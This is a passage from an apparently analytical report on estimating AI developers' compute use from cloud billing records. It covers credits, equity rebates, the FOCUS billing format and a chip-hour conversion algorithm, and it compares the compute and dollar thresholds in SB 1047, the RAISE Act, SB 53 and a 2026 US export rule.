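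Even if the leaked figures are accurate, they exclude training. They follow accrual accounting, which assigns a cost to the period when the customer used the service, so they avoid the timing problem in the earlier example of a prepaid commitment. According to the same leak, the revenue share was $411 million in the third quarter of 2025, compared with $3.65 billion for inference. At that ratio, counting the revenue share as compute spending would inflate an estimate of OpenAI's computing by about a tenth, much less than the uncertainty about the price of that computing.

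### Anthropic's deals with Amazon and Google

Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic has had two large cloud investors from early on. Public reporting cited by the FTC describes both Amazon's and Google's shares as non-voting. No public document breaks either investment down into cash and credits, and the FTC's findings on discounts don't identify which partnership they concern. Less is therefore known about Anthropic's hourly rates than about OpenAI's in 2016.

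Anthropic's choice of chip also makes its compute use harder to estimate from its spending. It works with Amazon's chip designers on Trainium, whose second version costs about a third less per operation than an H100 at AWS's capacity-block prices. Anthropic presumably pays less than these prices for both. An estimate would therefore require knowing how Anthropic divided its spending between the two chips, as well as its exact discount.

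Anthropic has signed larger contracts since the FTC finished its study. In October 2025 it announced that it would use up to one million of Google's TPUs, in a deal worth tens of billions of dollars. The next month it committed to buying $30 billion of computing from Azure, while Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and Nvidia up to $10 billion. The Azure commitment is six times Microsoft's maximum investment, so here too most of the money must come from sources other than the cloud company. In 2026 Anthropic also arranged to buy most of the computing at xAI's Colossus data centre in Tennessee, according to Sherwood News. Because Anthropic uses several providers, each one's records cover only part of its computing.

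These customers are already known, and their investors know a good deal about their plans. In an internal document that FTC staff reviewed, one cloud company described its partnership as a "multi-year crystal ball" into future demand for AI infrastructure. Putting a customer in the wrong tier matters more when the customer is a smaller developer that exchanges shares for computing without such close contact with its investor, or when a regulator relies on spending figures to identify large customers.

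### Computing from venture investors

Some venture investors supply computing to the companies they back. In 2023, Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross set up Andromeda, a cluster of 2,512 H100s for startups in their portfolio. Running all year, it would provide 22 million chip-hours, or about 3 × 10^25 operations at 40% utilisation. A startup using the whole cluster would take just over three years to reach 10^26 operations. Press reports in 2024 described a similar programme at Andreessen Horowitz, called Oxygen, with plans for more than 20,000 GPUs. It offered startups GPU time at reduced rates, sometimes in exchange for shares.

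When an investor provides startups with chips, the cloud provider bills the investor if the chips are rented, and there is no cloud bill if the investor owns them. Suppose a fund rents 1,000 H100s for a year at $2.35 an hour and gives ten of its startups the use of 100 chips each, free of charge. The provider sees a single customer that spends $20.6 million. If strict checks applied to customers spending $10 million or more, the provider would examine the fund closely, even though the fund itself used no computing and each startup used only about $2.1 million worth.

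The opposite error is more serious. The fund could give all 1,000 chips to one startup, which would then use more than enough compute to reach the strict tier without having an account with the provider. The bill would look the same in both cases, so the provider would have to ask the fund who uses the machines, as it would with a reseller. A fund that has bought shares in its users should be able to answer easily, because it will have investigated them before investing.

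### Shares that suppliers give their customers

In a few recent deals, the supplier has given shares to the developer rather than receiving them. In March 2025 the specialist cloud company CoreWeave agreed to provide OpenAI with computing for up to $11.9 billion over about five years. As part of the deal, CoreWeave promised to give OpenAI $350 million of its shares when it went public.

If OpenAI gave nothing for the shares beyond signing the contract, they amount to a 2.9% rebate. The revenue rules treat the shares as a payment to a customer, so CoreWeave should subtract their original value, $350 million, from its revenue over the life of the contract. A regulator using OpenAI's invoices would not need to correct for the shares, because the invoices still follow the contract price per chip. A regulator using CoreWeave's revenue would underestimate the computing by 2.9%. That error would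 have stayed the same even if the shares had tripled, making the rebate worth almost 9% to OpenAI, because CoreWeave's accounts would still have shown the original value.

AMD, Nvidia's main rival in AI chips, made a much larger offer in October 2025. It gave OpenAI a warrant, which is a right to buy shares at a set price, for up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent each. OpenAI earns the shares in stages as it takes delivery of up to six gigawatts of AMD chips and as AMD's share price passes a series of targets, the last of which is $600. At that price, all 160 million shares would be worth $96 billion.

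The size of this rebate depends on when the warrant is valued. Suppose the six gigawatts of chips cost $100 billion, an invented round number. A stake worth $96 billion would make them almost free. But on the day of the deal, nobody knew whether AMD's shares would reach $600 or whether OpenAI would buy all the chips, so the warrant was worth much less. Accounting rules use the value on the grant date, and AMD subtracts that smaller amount from its revenue as it sells the chips.

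The warrant does not necessarily affect any cloud bill. If a cloud company buys the AMD chips and rents them to OpenAI, it pays AMD's invoice price and bases its charges to OpenAI on that price, while AMD gives the shares directly to OpenAI. As with Beijing's refunds for computing costs, the provider's records would still reflect the chip-hours it supplied, even though OpenAI's effective price had fallen. OpenAI could afford more computing than its rivals for the same net cost, and the extra computing would appear on its bills.

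## Working back from a bill to chip-hours

An invoice total combines many products, prices and payment dates, so outsiders can only guess how much computing a bill like OpenAI's covers. But the provider builds each invoice from records of individual machines. A regulator who can see those records, or ask for totals calculated from them, can work out a customer's chip-hours without knowing the discount.

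### What each billing row contains

Every large cloud provider developed its own format for billing records. The FinOps Foundation, an industry group for people who manage cloud spending, now publishes a common format called FOCUS. It approved the current version, 1.4, on 4 June 2026 (FinOps Foundation, 2026). AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure and Oracle all offer billing data in some version of FOCUS.

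The FinOps Foundation's *FinOps Open Cost and Usage Specification* (2026) describes a table in which each row is one charge with four different costs. Suppose an H100-hour has a list price of $7.00. The customer has negotiated 10% off and has a prepaid commitment that lowers the rate to $4.20. The last column shows what the provider would record for one chip-hour covered by the commitment.

| Cost | Meaning | One H100-hour |
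|---|---|---|
| List cost | quantity × published price, before any discount | $7.00 |
| Contracted cost | quantity × negotiated price, before commitment discounts | $6.30 |
| Effective cost | cost after all discounts, with prepaid commitments spread over the usage they cover | $4.20 |
| Billed cost | amount invoiced for this row | $0.00 |

The billed cost is zero because the customer pays for the commitment on a separate row. The FinOps Foundation's *Cost Comparison* explains that list cost minus contracted cost is the saving from negotiation (here $0.70), and contracted cost minus effective cost is the saving from the commitment (here $2.10). Effective cost is the same as amortised cost in the earlier twelve-month example, but differs from the effective price, which also counts credits and shares.

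Another column, consumed quantity, gives the amount the customer used, such as a number of hours. It is the most useful column for measuring compute because discounts and credits don't affect it. Use of a rented machine is normally counted in hours of the whole machine, so the number of chips per machine has to come from another source.

The FinOps Foundation's *Charge Category* divides billing rows into five types. Usage rows cover services the customer consumed, and purchase rows cover things bought in advance or on a recurring basis, including commitments. Credits, taxes and adjustments have their own rows, so a credit doesn't change the usage rows. Other columns show whether the price was standard, committed or "dynamic" (which includes spot prices), and whether the customer used the commitment or reservation.

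### Azure's own format, and how closely exports follow FOCUS

FOCUS puts actual and amortised costs in one table, but Azure's own format splits them into two exports. In Microsoft's example, a one-year commitment costs $365. The actual-cost export shows a $365 purchase and no charge for the usage it covers, while the amortised export spreads the cost over the year at $1 a day. Microsoft says about 99% of the rows are otherwise the same in both. Either export should therefore give the same chip-hours, but anyone who wants both views of cost has to store nearly everything twice.

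The common format matters more to a regulator who collects data from several providers. Microsoft says the four largest sources of FOCUS data use different labels for types of charge in their own formats. They also record list cost differently. Finout's *List Cost*, a guide from a seller of cost-tracking software, takes list cost from existing columns for AWS and Google but calculates it for Azure by multiplying the pay-as-you-go price by the quantity.

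Providers don't yet follow the specification completely. Microsoft's *Conformance full report* finds that an export based on a preview of version 1.2 fully meets 91.7% of the requirements. Nebius, a specialist AI cloud, warns of a "known industry limitation" in its consumed-quantity column. Version 1.4 requires that column only under certain conditions. Pricing quantity, the amount the provider charges for, is always required and could be used instead if its unit is also machine-hours.

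An auditor can check the quantities against the provider's hardware. A provider with 10,000 H100s can't supply more than 7.3 million H100-hours in a 730-hour month. If its usage rows add up to more, the columns or the product codes contain an error.

### What providers already collect

FOCUS shows what large clouds can export, but many smaller providers also rent out AI chips. In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Heim, Fist and colleagues examined which of the data that cloud providers already have could help enforce AI rules. They spoke to large and small providers and read the published policies of six providers, including AWS, CoreWeave and Lambda Labs.

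| Data | Examples | Do providers collect it? | Can customers falsify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer information | name, billing address, card details, internet addresses | yes | much of it |
| Technical data for billing | type of hardware, hours used | yes | very difficult or impossible |
| Data about the cluster | power use, traffic between machines | yes | partly, probably at a cost in performance |
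| Data about each machine | how busy the chips and their memory are | some do | partly, probably at a cost in performance |
| The work itself | code, training data, settings | no | – |

The conversion needs only the hardware type and hours from the provider's technical data, and these are also the hardest data to falsify. The evidence that providers keep these records is strong despite the small sample, because hourly billing depends on them. The claim that providers monitor individual machines depends more on what they told the researchers, and Heim and colleagues say that only some do it. Customer information is the least reliable part, since an accurate count of chip-hours is of little use if the provider attributes it to a false name.

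Heim and colleagues distinguish two ways to estimate how much computing a customer uses. The theoretical method uses the calculation from the first section, taking hours from billing data and assuming a utilisation. The empirical method uses measurements from the machines, such as counts of the instructions each chip has executed. It is more accurate but requires more access to the customer's machines.

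### The conversion step by step

The theoretical method can be written as a short algorithm for FOCUS data.

1. Select the rows for the period in which the customer used the service, regardless of the invoice date.
2. Keep the usage rows. Drop purchases, credits, taxes and adjustments.
3. Drop rows for unused commitments. Count unused capacity reservations in a separate total.
4. Look up each product code in a table of chip models and the number of chips per machine. Drop rows that don't include AI chips.
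5. Multiply machine-hours by chips per machine to get chip-hours.
6. Multiply chip-hours by the chip's total processing performance (TPP) to get TPP-hours.
7. Match each account to a verified customer, and add up all of that customer's rows.

The first two steps remove errors caused by the timing of payments. In the twelve-month example, they would give 29,200 chip-hours for January, even though the customer paid almost $4 million that month.

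Step 3 is easy to miss. The usage category in FOCUS includes the cost of commitments that the customer didn't use, so counting every usage row can include computing that never happened. Refunds can also appear as negative usage rows. A row that corrects a metering error should reduce the chip-hours, but a refund for poor service shouldn't, because the machine still ran.

Step 4 takes the most work because providers sell many machine types and often rename or replace them. The provider is the obvious choice to maintain the table, since it already knows which chips are in each machine. Microsoft's *Data dictionary* describes a similar calculation for ordinary processors, defining core-hours as a machine's number of virtual processors multiplied by its usage quantity.

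In step 7, an account number identifies who has a contract with the provider, but it may not identify who owns that customer. One company can open several billing accounts, and its subsidiaries can open more. The provider can combine these accounts only if its identity checks have found the common owner.

### A sample bill

A hypothetical customer rents machines with eight chips each. The list price is $56 an hour for an H100 machine and $112 for a B200 machine. The customer has committed to paying for ten H100 machines all month at $33.60 an hour each, 40% below list. This commitment lowers the price but doesn't reserve any machines. The customer also rents H100 machines on spot terms for $14 an hour and B200 machines at a negotiated 10% discount.

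| Row | Category | Machine-hours | Billed cost | Effective cost | List cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly commitment fee | purchase | – | $245,280 | $0 | $245,280 |
| H100, commitment used | usage | 6,000 | $0 | $201,600 | $336,000 |
| H100, commitment unused | usage | 1,300 | $0 | $43,680 | $72,800 |
| H100, spot | usage | 2,000 | $28,000 | $28,000 | $112,000 |
| B200, pay-as-you-go | usage | 500 | $50,400 | $50,400 | $56,000 |
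| Storage | usage | – | $12,000 | $12,000 | $12,000 |
| Promotional credit | credit | – | −$60,000 | −$60,000 | −$60,000 |
| Total | – | – | $275,680 | $275,680 | $774,080 |

Only three rows remain after step 4. The TPP figures use each chip's rated 16-bit speed. List-equivalent spend is the customer's usage valued at list prices, regardless of what the customer paid.

| Row | Chip-hours | TPP per chip | TPP-hours | List-equivalent spend |
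|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, commitment used | 48,000 | 15,824 | 760 million | $336,000 |
| H100, spot | 16,000 | 15,824 | 253 million | $112,000 |
| B200, pay-as-you-go | 4,000 | 36,000 | 144 million | $56,000 |
| Total | 68,000 | – | 1,157 million | $504,000 |

Dividing the invoice total of $275,680 by the H100's list price of $7.00 per chip-hour would give about 39,400 chip-hours, 42% too few. With a $300,000 credit, the invoice would have been only $35,680, but the algorithm would still have given 68,000 chip-hours.

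Adding up the whole list-cost column doesn't give the right answer either. The total, $774,080, is 54% more than the list-equivalent spend on AI chips because it includes storage, the unused commitment, and both the commitment fee and the usage that the fee paid for. The FinOps Foundation warns about this double counting. The credit reduces the total, because FOCUS gives a credit the same list cost as its billed cost.

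At 40% utilisation, 1,157 million TPP-hours amount to about 1.0 × 10^23 operations on 16-bit numbers. If that utilisation is right, no single training run on these machines can have used more operations than this, though the customer may have split them among many smaller jobs.

The same rows can show how many chips a customer ran at once, which total spending can't. This customer ran 93 chips on average, but if all the spot use fell within two days, they ran more than 330 spot chips at a time. Microsoft says usage rows generally cover an hour or a day, so the provider can calculate an average for each period. Heim and colleagues want providers to estimate both the rate and the total, because a developer could do part of a training run at one provider and finish it at another. Each total might then be below the threshold, but the rate would still suggest a large project.

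### List-equivalent spend

List-equivalent spend is simpler to calculate than TPP-hours because the provider doesn't need the number of chips in each machine or a performance rating. It only needs to identify the usage rows for AI chips and add up their list-cost column. The result is still in dollars.

This measure always ranks customers correctly by compute use if they rent the same chip from the same provider at the same list price. For customers A and B in the first section, it gives $4 million and $8 million, the same ratio as their computing, even though B paid less.

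The measure removes the effect of discounts and credits but still reflects differences between providers' list prices. The table shows the value of the sample customer's 64,000 H100-hours at four of the list prices from spring 2026.

| Provider | List price per H100-hour | List-equivalent spend |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Azure | $12.29 | $786,560 |
| Google Cloud | $11.06 | $707,840 |
| AWS | $6.88 | $440,320 |
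| Spheron | $3.94 | $252,160 |

With a threshold of $500,000 a month, a customer with this usage would face strict checks at Azure and Google but not at AWS or Spheron. Valuing all usage at one market price would remove this difference. The FinOps Foundation's *List Unit Price* defines list price as a price the provider publishes, so the FOCUS column alone can't supply a single market price.

Changes in list prices also affect the measure. AWS's 44% cut in June 2025 would have lowered the list-equivalent spend of a customer with steady H100 use by the same percentage. A provider whose large customers mostly have private contracts with fixed rates could move customers into a different tier by changing its list price, with little effect on its revenue.

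Spot capacity can cause another error. FOCUS attaches the list price to a product code, so a provider that gives spot machines their own code might report the spot price as the list price. In the sample bill, the spot row's list cost would then be $28,000 instead of $112,000, and list-equivalent spend would fall from $504,000 to $420,000. To avoid this, the regulator could require providers to value spot use at the same machine's pay-as-you-go price. Some chips have no pay-as-you-go price, as Google's documentation indicated for the H200 and B200, so the regulator would have to choose a substitute.

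### Charges that don't identify a chip

The conversion needs a row in the bill that names a machine, and bills for some AI services don't have one. Providers that let customers send requests to a model usually charge by the token, a piece of text about the length of a short word. SiliconANGLE's *The next frontier for FOCUS* (2026) reports that billing frameworks were never designed for this use. Version 1.5 of FOCUS is supposed to add price lists and built-in token tracking, according to Techstrong IT's *FinOps Foundation Extends Specification to Rein In Cloud Costs*. That would make token use easier to compare across providers, but it still wouldn't show how many chip-hours the tokens took.

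A token count can be roughly converted into chip-hours if the size of the model is known. Running a model takes about two operations per token for each parameter (an adjustable number in the model) that it uses for that token. A model that uses 70 billion parameters therefore needs about 1.4 × 10^11 operations per token. A billion tokens would take 1.4 × 10^20 operations, or about 100 H100-hours at 40% utilisation. Utilisation is often lower when chips answer requests, so the true number of hours could be several times higher. Developers also keep the size of many commercial models secret, perhaps sometimes even from the cloud company that sells access to them.

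Leaving these services out does little harm if the aim is to find people who train large models, because a customer who can only send requests to a finished model can't use the chips to train one. Heim and colleagues exclude access to finished models from their proposal. Services that adapt a model to a customer's data and charge by the token are harder to classify, since they do train a model, though usually with far less computing than it took to build.

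Bundled contracts are a bigger problem for the strictest tier because they are more likely to involve large customers. A provider might charge a flat monthly fee for 1,000 chips together with storage, networking and technical support. The billing row could then show a quantity of one month and no machine-hours. If the contract specifies the number of chips, the customer has 730,000 reserved chip-hours in a month of 730 hours. If it specifies only an amount of electrical power or a level of spending, the provider would have to look up which machines it assigned to the customer.

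Customers can also rent part of a chip. An H100 can be split into as many as seven separate parts, so the table of product codes must allow fractions of a chip. Counting one of seven equal parts as a whole chip would overstate the customer's use sevenfold. When several customers take turns on the same chip, each bill may show a full hour, and the total could exceed the hours the chip was available.

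The FinOps Foundation's *Introducing FOCUS 1.3* (2025) describes a way to divide the cost of shared resources, but a provider could divide it by processor or memory use, which may not match use of the AI chip. The resulting errors mostly affect small customers, since training a large model requires many whole chips.

### Resellers and idle chips

When a reseller rents machines from a large cloud and rents them out again, the cloud's records list the reseller as the customer. The reseller has the end customer's record, but it may not know which other providers that customer uses. FOCUS has separate columns for the company that sells the service, the one that sends the invoice and the one that hosts the machines. But if the customer didn't choose the host and the seller doesn't disclose it, the seller's own name goes in the host column, so the end customer's bill might not show whose data centre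 was used.

A regulator who collects data from both the host and the reseller could count the same chip-hours twice. FOCUS has rules to prevent double counting of money. For example, it sets billed cost to zero in data from a company that isn't responsible for the invoice. A regulator would need a similar rule for chip-hours, such as counting them only in the records of the company that verified the end user. The regulator could then check each reseller's report against the host's total for that reseller. If a reseller rented a million chip-hours from the host but reported only 600,000, it would have to explain the other 400,000.

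A count of chip-hours can include or exclude reserved chips that sit idle. FOCUS labels reserved capacity as used or unused, so a provider can report both totals. If the commitment in the sample bill had reserved its ten machines, the customer would have had 78,400 chip-hours available and used 68,000. The hours used are closer to how much computing the customer did, while the hours available are a better guide to how much they could have done.

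Even the lower figure can be too high. A machine that is switched on counts as used, although its chips may be idle or waiting for data. Detecting this requires measurements of how busy each chip is, which only some providers collect. Power consumption is a rougher guide, since a busy machine uses much more electricity than an idle one. Heim and colleagues point out that power doesn't rise in proportion to performance, so the provider would have to calibrate the estimate for each type of chip.

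### The choice of numerical precision

AI chips can work with numbers of different lengths, and most are faster with shorter ones. An H100 can do about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, though its TPP is the same in both cases. At 40% utilisation, the sample customer could have done 1.0 × 10^23 operations with 16-bit numbers or 2.1 × 10^23 with 8-bit numbers, and the billing rows would be identical.

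The assumed chip speed matters even when nobody deliberately changes the precision. Heim and colleagues estimate that 10^26 operations would take around 60,000 H100s running for 90 days at 34% utilisation. At the 16-bit speed used for the sample bill, it would take about 38,000 with the same duration and utilisation.

TPP doesn't always cancel the effect of precision either. Under the export rules, a chip's rating is its highest TPP at any bit length. By Nvidia's published speeds, a B200 has a TPP of about 36,000 at 16, 8 or 4 bits. The newer B300 has about the same 16-bit speed but is 50% faster with 4-bit numbers, which raises its rating to about 54,000. A customer who moved from B200s to B300s and kept training with 16-bit numbers would record 50% more TPP-hours for the same work.

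## Dollar and hardware thresholds in law

Lawmakers have used different units to identify large users of computing. California's SB 1047 and New York's first RAISE Act combined a count of operations with a dollar amount, but neither used the price the developer actually paid. The US export rule of November 2026 uses total processing performance (TPP) and has no dollar measure.

### SB 1047 and the market price of training

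California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest AI models to write safety plans, hire outside auditors every year and be able to shut a model down. It would have covered a new model if training took more than 10^26 operations and those operations cost more than $100 million (AGORA, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, 2024). The developer would have had to calculate the cost from the "average market prices of cloud compute" at the start of training. The governor vetoed the bill in September 2024, so its thresholds never took effect, but New York later borrowed them.

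Under SB 1047's method, a developer with a large discount, one that paid in credits and one that owned its chips would therefore all have had the same cost for the same training run. In the earlier example of a developer that exchanged shares for 200 million H100-hours, the cash bill ranged from nothing to $1 billion, depending on how the companies wrote the deal. At SemiAnalysis's composite price of $2.80 per H100-hour for March 2026, the method gives $560 million in every version, assuming all the computing went into one model.

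A regulator could apply the same method to everything a cloud customer uses. Standard-price spend is a customer's usage valued at one reference market price for all providers:

Standard-price spend = Σ (chip-hours × reference price of that chip)

At a reference price of $2.80, the sample customer's 64,000 H100-hours are worth $179,200 at every provider, whereas their list-equivalent spend was three times as high at Azure as at Spheron. Standard-price spend still varies with the type of chip, because rental prices aren't exactly proportional to performance. The same customer's 4,000 B200-hours made up 12% of its TPP-hours but less than 8% of its standard-price spend, using the April 2026 composite price of $3.68.

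### The break-even price

SB 1047 covered a model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. A run of exactly 10^26 operations costs $100 million if the price is one dollar per 10^18 operations. At that rate, the price of a chip-hour in dollars is the number of operations the chip does in an hour, divided by 10^18.

With 16-bit numbers and 40% utilisation, an H100 does about 1.42 × 10^18 operations in an hour. A run of 10^26 operations therefore takes about 70 million H100-hours. It costs more than $100 million only if the market price is above $1.42 per H100-hour. The table repeats the calculation for the B200 and for 8-bit numbers, which both chips process twice as fast.

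| Chip and number length | Chip-hours for 10^26 operations | Break-even price | Composite price, spring 2026 | Cost of 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 70.2 million | $1.42 | $2.80 | $197 million |
| H100, 8-bit | 35.1 million | $2.85 | $2.80 | $98 million |
| B200, 16-bit | 30.9 million | $3.24 | $3.68 | $114 million |
| B200, 8-bit | 15.4 million | $6.48 | $3.68 | $57 million |

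A training run just over 10^26 operations would have met the cost condition on either chip with 16-bit numbers, but on neither with 8-bit numbers, because 8-bit operations cost less and the bill counted them the same as 16-bit ones. On B200s, $100 million buys about 1.8 × 10^26 8-bit operations, so the cost condition would have raised the compute threshold by more than three quarters. Real training runs usually mix the two formats, so their cost falls in between.

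Utilisation matters as well. If an H100 manages only 30% of its rated speed on 16-bit numbers, the break-even price falls to $1.07.

The start date could also decide whether the bill applied. If Ornn's B200 index counted as the market average, 10^26 operations with 16-bit numbers would have cost $71 million at the beginning of the index's six-week rise in spring 2026 and $153 million at the end. A developer who started at the beginning of the rise instead of the end would have avoided the bill's requirements.

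For a covered model that someone else fine-tuned (trained further), the thresholds were 3 × 10^25 operations and $10 million. These put the break-even price at only $0.47 per H100-hour, so the dollar threshold would rarely have mattered.

### Who sets the price, and how it changes

SB 1047 let the developer assess prices, as long as the assessment was reasonable. It named no index and didn't specify whether "market prices" meant advertised rates, completed rentals or long contracts. For 16-bit training on H100s in 2026, 10^26 operations cost $165 million at the March price for one-year contracts, $192 million at October's price for completed rentals and $248 million at October's median advertised price, all above the bill's $100 million threshold. On B200s, the cost was close to $100 million, so a developer would have had a reason to choose an index with low prices.

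An earlier version of the bill included a pricing rule, omitted from the later text, that might have made market prices easier to establish. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), an analysis of the June version, describes a duty for operators of large computing clusters to publish a uniform price schedule. They could still offer free or discounted access to public bodies, universities and noncommercial researchers. The rule would have made private discounts for commercial customers much harder to give and provided developers with a public price to use.

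From 2026, the $100 million threshold would have risen every year with California's consumer price index. A 3% rise would have made it $103 million and raised the H100's break-even price from $1.42 to $1.47. Chip rental prices can change by far more than 3% within months.

Over a longer period, the adjustment would have worked in the wrong direction if computing became cheaper. If the number of operations a dollar buys grew by 32% a year, the trend Hobbhahn and Besiroglu estimated from purchase prices, the cost of 10^26 operations would fall from $197 million to $100 million in about 29 months. With the threshold rising by 3% a year, the cost would fall to the threshold almost three months sooner. From then on, a developer could use more compute each year without being covered.

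### Arguments over the cost condition

The Assembly committee presented the cost condition as protection for startups and smaller developers. It thought the bill's duties weren't onerous, partly because they applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. From 2027, a state agency could have changed the number of operations in the definition, but only the legislature could have changed the dollar figure.

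The committee warned that the state might need a new law if training with 10^26 operations became cheaper than $100 million and such models proved dangerous. The agency would also have had little room to lower the compute threshold. Lowering it below 5.1 × 10^25 operations would have had no effect, because that is how many operations $100 million buys at the H100's composite price. The European Union uses a threshold of 10^25 operations for a comparable purpose, which would cost only about $20 million at the same price.

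In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, the blogger thezvi opposed the cost condition because he wanted a stronger bill. An earlier draft had covered any model trained on more than 10^26 operations and any model expected to be as capable as one trained on 10^26 operations in 2024. The capability test would have become stricter over time, because developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computing. He argued that the new version would become weaker as computing got cheaper, and he expected the cost of 10^26 operations to fall below $100 million before the end of 2024.

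thezvi's forecast relied on rough estimates by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who had put the cost of 10^26 operations at $70 million, or $110 million on A100s. If the first figure was for H100s, it matches the rents of the time only if the chips ran at close to full rated speed. At 100% utilisation, 10^26 operations take 28 million H100-hours, so $70 million implies $2.49 an hour, within SemiAnalysis's range for one-year contracts in the second quarter of 2024. At 40% utilisation, the same hourly rent raises the cost to $175 million. The table suggests that thezvi was right about the direction but too early for 16-bit training.

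He also thought the change might do little harm in practice, because the leading models would soon need far more computing than $100 million could buy, so the exemption would mostly help developers behind the leaders. He rejected the idea that a company spending that much on one model was too small to comply.

He approved of the bill's use of market prices to set penalties, because a developer couldn't reduce a fine by reporting a low training cost. Fines for violations that caused serious harm or an imminent threat to public safety could reach 10% of the market value of the training compute for a first violation and 30% for later ones. For 10^26 operations on H100s at $2.80 an hour, these limits are about $20 million and $59 million.

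Governor Gavin Newsom objected for a different reason. He wrote in his veto message that a law focused on the most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. Egan and Heim had acknowledged the same limitation in their own threshold, and neither a better price index nor a switch from dollars to operations would remove it.

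### SB 1047's customer checks

The bill also had rules for companies that rent out computing from clusters with fast networking and a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second. That is about 101,000 H100s working with 16-bit numbers, or half as many with 8-bit numbers.

When a customer used enough computing to train a covered model, the operator had to record the customer's identity, contact details and business purpose, and assess whether the customer intended to train such a model. The record included the "means and source of payment" but not the amount paid, as in the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal. Whether these requirements applied depended on the number of operations and their market value.

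The operator also had to log the internet addresses the customer used, keep records for seven years and be able to shut down the customer's models. It had to check the information again each time the customer used this much computing. Fines for breaking these rules started at up to $50,000, which is small compared with the roughly $197 million an operator would earn from 70 million H100-hours at $2.80.

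An operator could have counted chip-hours from its own records and applied a market price without asking about discounts or credits granted elsewhere. But the bill set no period for adding up a customer's use. A customer with 1,000 H100s would take eight years to use 70 million chip-hours, and it is unclear from the text whether that customer would eventually have needed a check.

The minimum cluster size would also have exempted a provider with 10,000 H100s from the customer checks, even though such a provider could host a training run of 10^26 operations in under ten months.

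### From compute costs to revenue in New York and California

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025 with the same two thresholds for a new model, 10^26 operations and $100 million. It also had developers assess compute cost using average cloud prices at the start of training, but specified US prices.

The act had a lower threshold for models made by distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a larger one. It covered a model distilled from a covered model if the compute cost exceeded $5 million, with no minimum number of operations. The amount of computing allowed under that threshold would therefore have changed with hardware rental prices. At SemiAnalysis's composite prices, $5 million bought 1.1 × 10^24 operations on H100s in late 2023 and 2.5 × 10^24 by March 2026.

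The act's main duties applied to developers whose total compute costs for covered models exceeded $100 million. Any developer that had trained even one new covered model had already passed that figure. The total mattered only for companies whose covered models were all distilled. Such a company would have needed about 20 models, at just over $5 million each, to pass the threshold.

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, defines a frontier model by operations alone, again with a threshold of 10^26. It applies its strictest duties to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York adopted the same revenue test when it amended the RAISE Act in 2026.

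| Law | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | $100 million | market value of the computing used to train one model |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | $10 million | market value of the computing used to fine-tune a covered model |
| RAISE Act, first version | $100 million | market value of the computing, first for one model and then for all of a developer's covered models |
| RAISE Act, first version | $5 million | market value of the computing used to distil one model |
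| SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | $500 million | gross revenue of the developer and its affiliates in the previous calendar year |

Revenue measures how much a company and its affiliates sell, including products that have nothing to do with AI. It doesn't change with cloud discounts and credits, or with the amount of computing the company uses. A new developer funded by investors could use 200 million H100-hours on a single model before selling anything. At $2.80 an hour, its compute cost would be $560 million, well within the strictest group under New York's first version, but its revenue would be zero. A small AI team inside a large retailer that trained a model just above 10^26 operations would have a lower compute cost, but its revenue would include all of the retailer's sales.

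Neither SB 53 nor the amended RAISE Act requires cloud providers to check their customers. A provider that wanted to use the revenue test would have to ask each customer for its revenue, which doesn't appear in billing records and which many private companies keep confidential.

### The export rule of November 2026

The BIS rule of 19 November 2026 bases its threshold on the chips available to a customer. A supplier needs a licence to provide advanced chips to a data centre outside the United States if it knows that the data centre gives, or will give, companies from listed countries access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP, the sum of the chips' TPP ratings. The listed countries are Macau and the 22 countries under US arms embargoes, including China, Russia and Iran. A company counts if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in one of them.

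National Law Review (2026) converts the threshold into numbers of chips.

| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

Price changes don't affect these chip counts, but BIS's method of rating chips does. The B300's rating reflects its 4-bit speed, so 223 B300s provide only about two thirds as much computing for 16-bit training as 334 B200s.

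The threshold is low compared with earlier US rules. According to National Law Review, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which BIS never enforced, would have let companies export 26.9 million TPP per customer per year without a licence. In May 2025, BIS advised exporters to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts. Assuming each H100 uses 1.4 kilowatts, including the server and cooling, 10 megawatts would supply about 7,000 chips. That counts the whole data centre, not just the part that listed companies use.

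Running 758 H100s for a year takes 6.64 million chip-hours. The rent depends on the price.

| Price | Per H100-hour | 758 H100s for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest in IntuitionLabs' survey | $1.38 | $9.2 million |
| One-year contract, March 2026 | $2.35 | $15.6 million |
| Completed rentals, October 2026 | $2.74 | $18.2 million |
| AWS list price | $6.88 | $45.7 million |
| Azure list price | $12.29 | $81.6 million |

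The AWS and Azure prices are for the United States, so rental prices at the foreign data centres covered by the rule may differ. Renting enough B200s to reach the rule's threshold costs about $10.8 million a year at April's composite price. A dollar threshold of $15.6 million a year would match the rule for a customer on the one-year contract, but a customer paying Azure's list price could rent only 145 H100s for that amount.

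The rule measures capacity, and the law firms' summaries include no minimum period of access. A Chinese company that rented 800 H100s for a week at $2.35 per chip-hour would pay about $316,000 and exceed the threshold. Another that rented 700 for a year at the same rate would pay $14.4 million and stay below it, despite using about 46 times as many chip-hours. BIS might consider a week of access too brief to matter when it reviews a licence application, but the data centre would still have to apply.

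Suppliers must also find out who the data centre's customers are and how it screens them, including whether anyone in a listed country directly or indirectly owns or controls them. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knew about the restricted use unless the supplier resolves the doubt first. A data centre can't tell which customers count towards the 12 million TPP until it has checked their ownership, so in practice it has to check small customers as well as large ones.

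### Doubts about how to count

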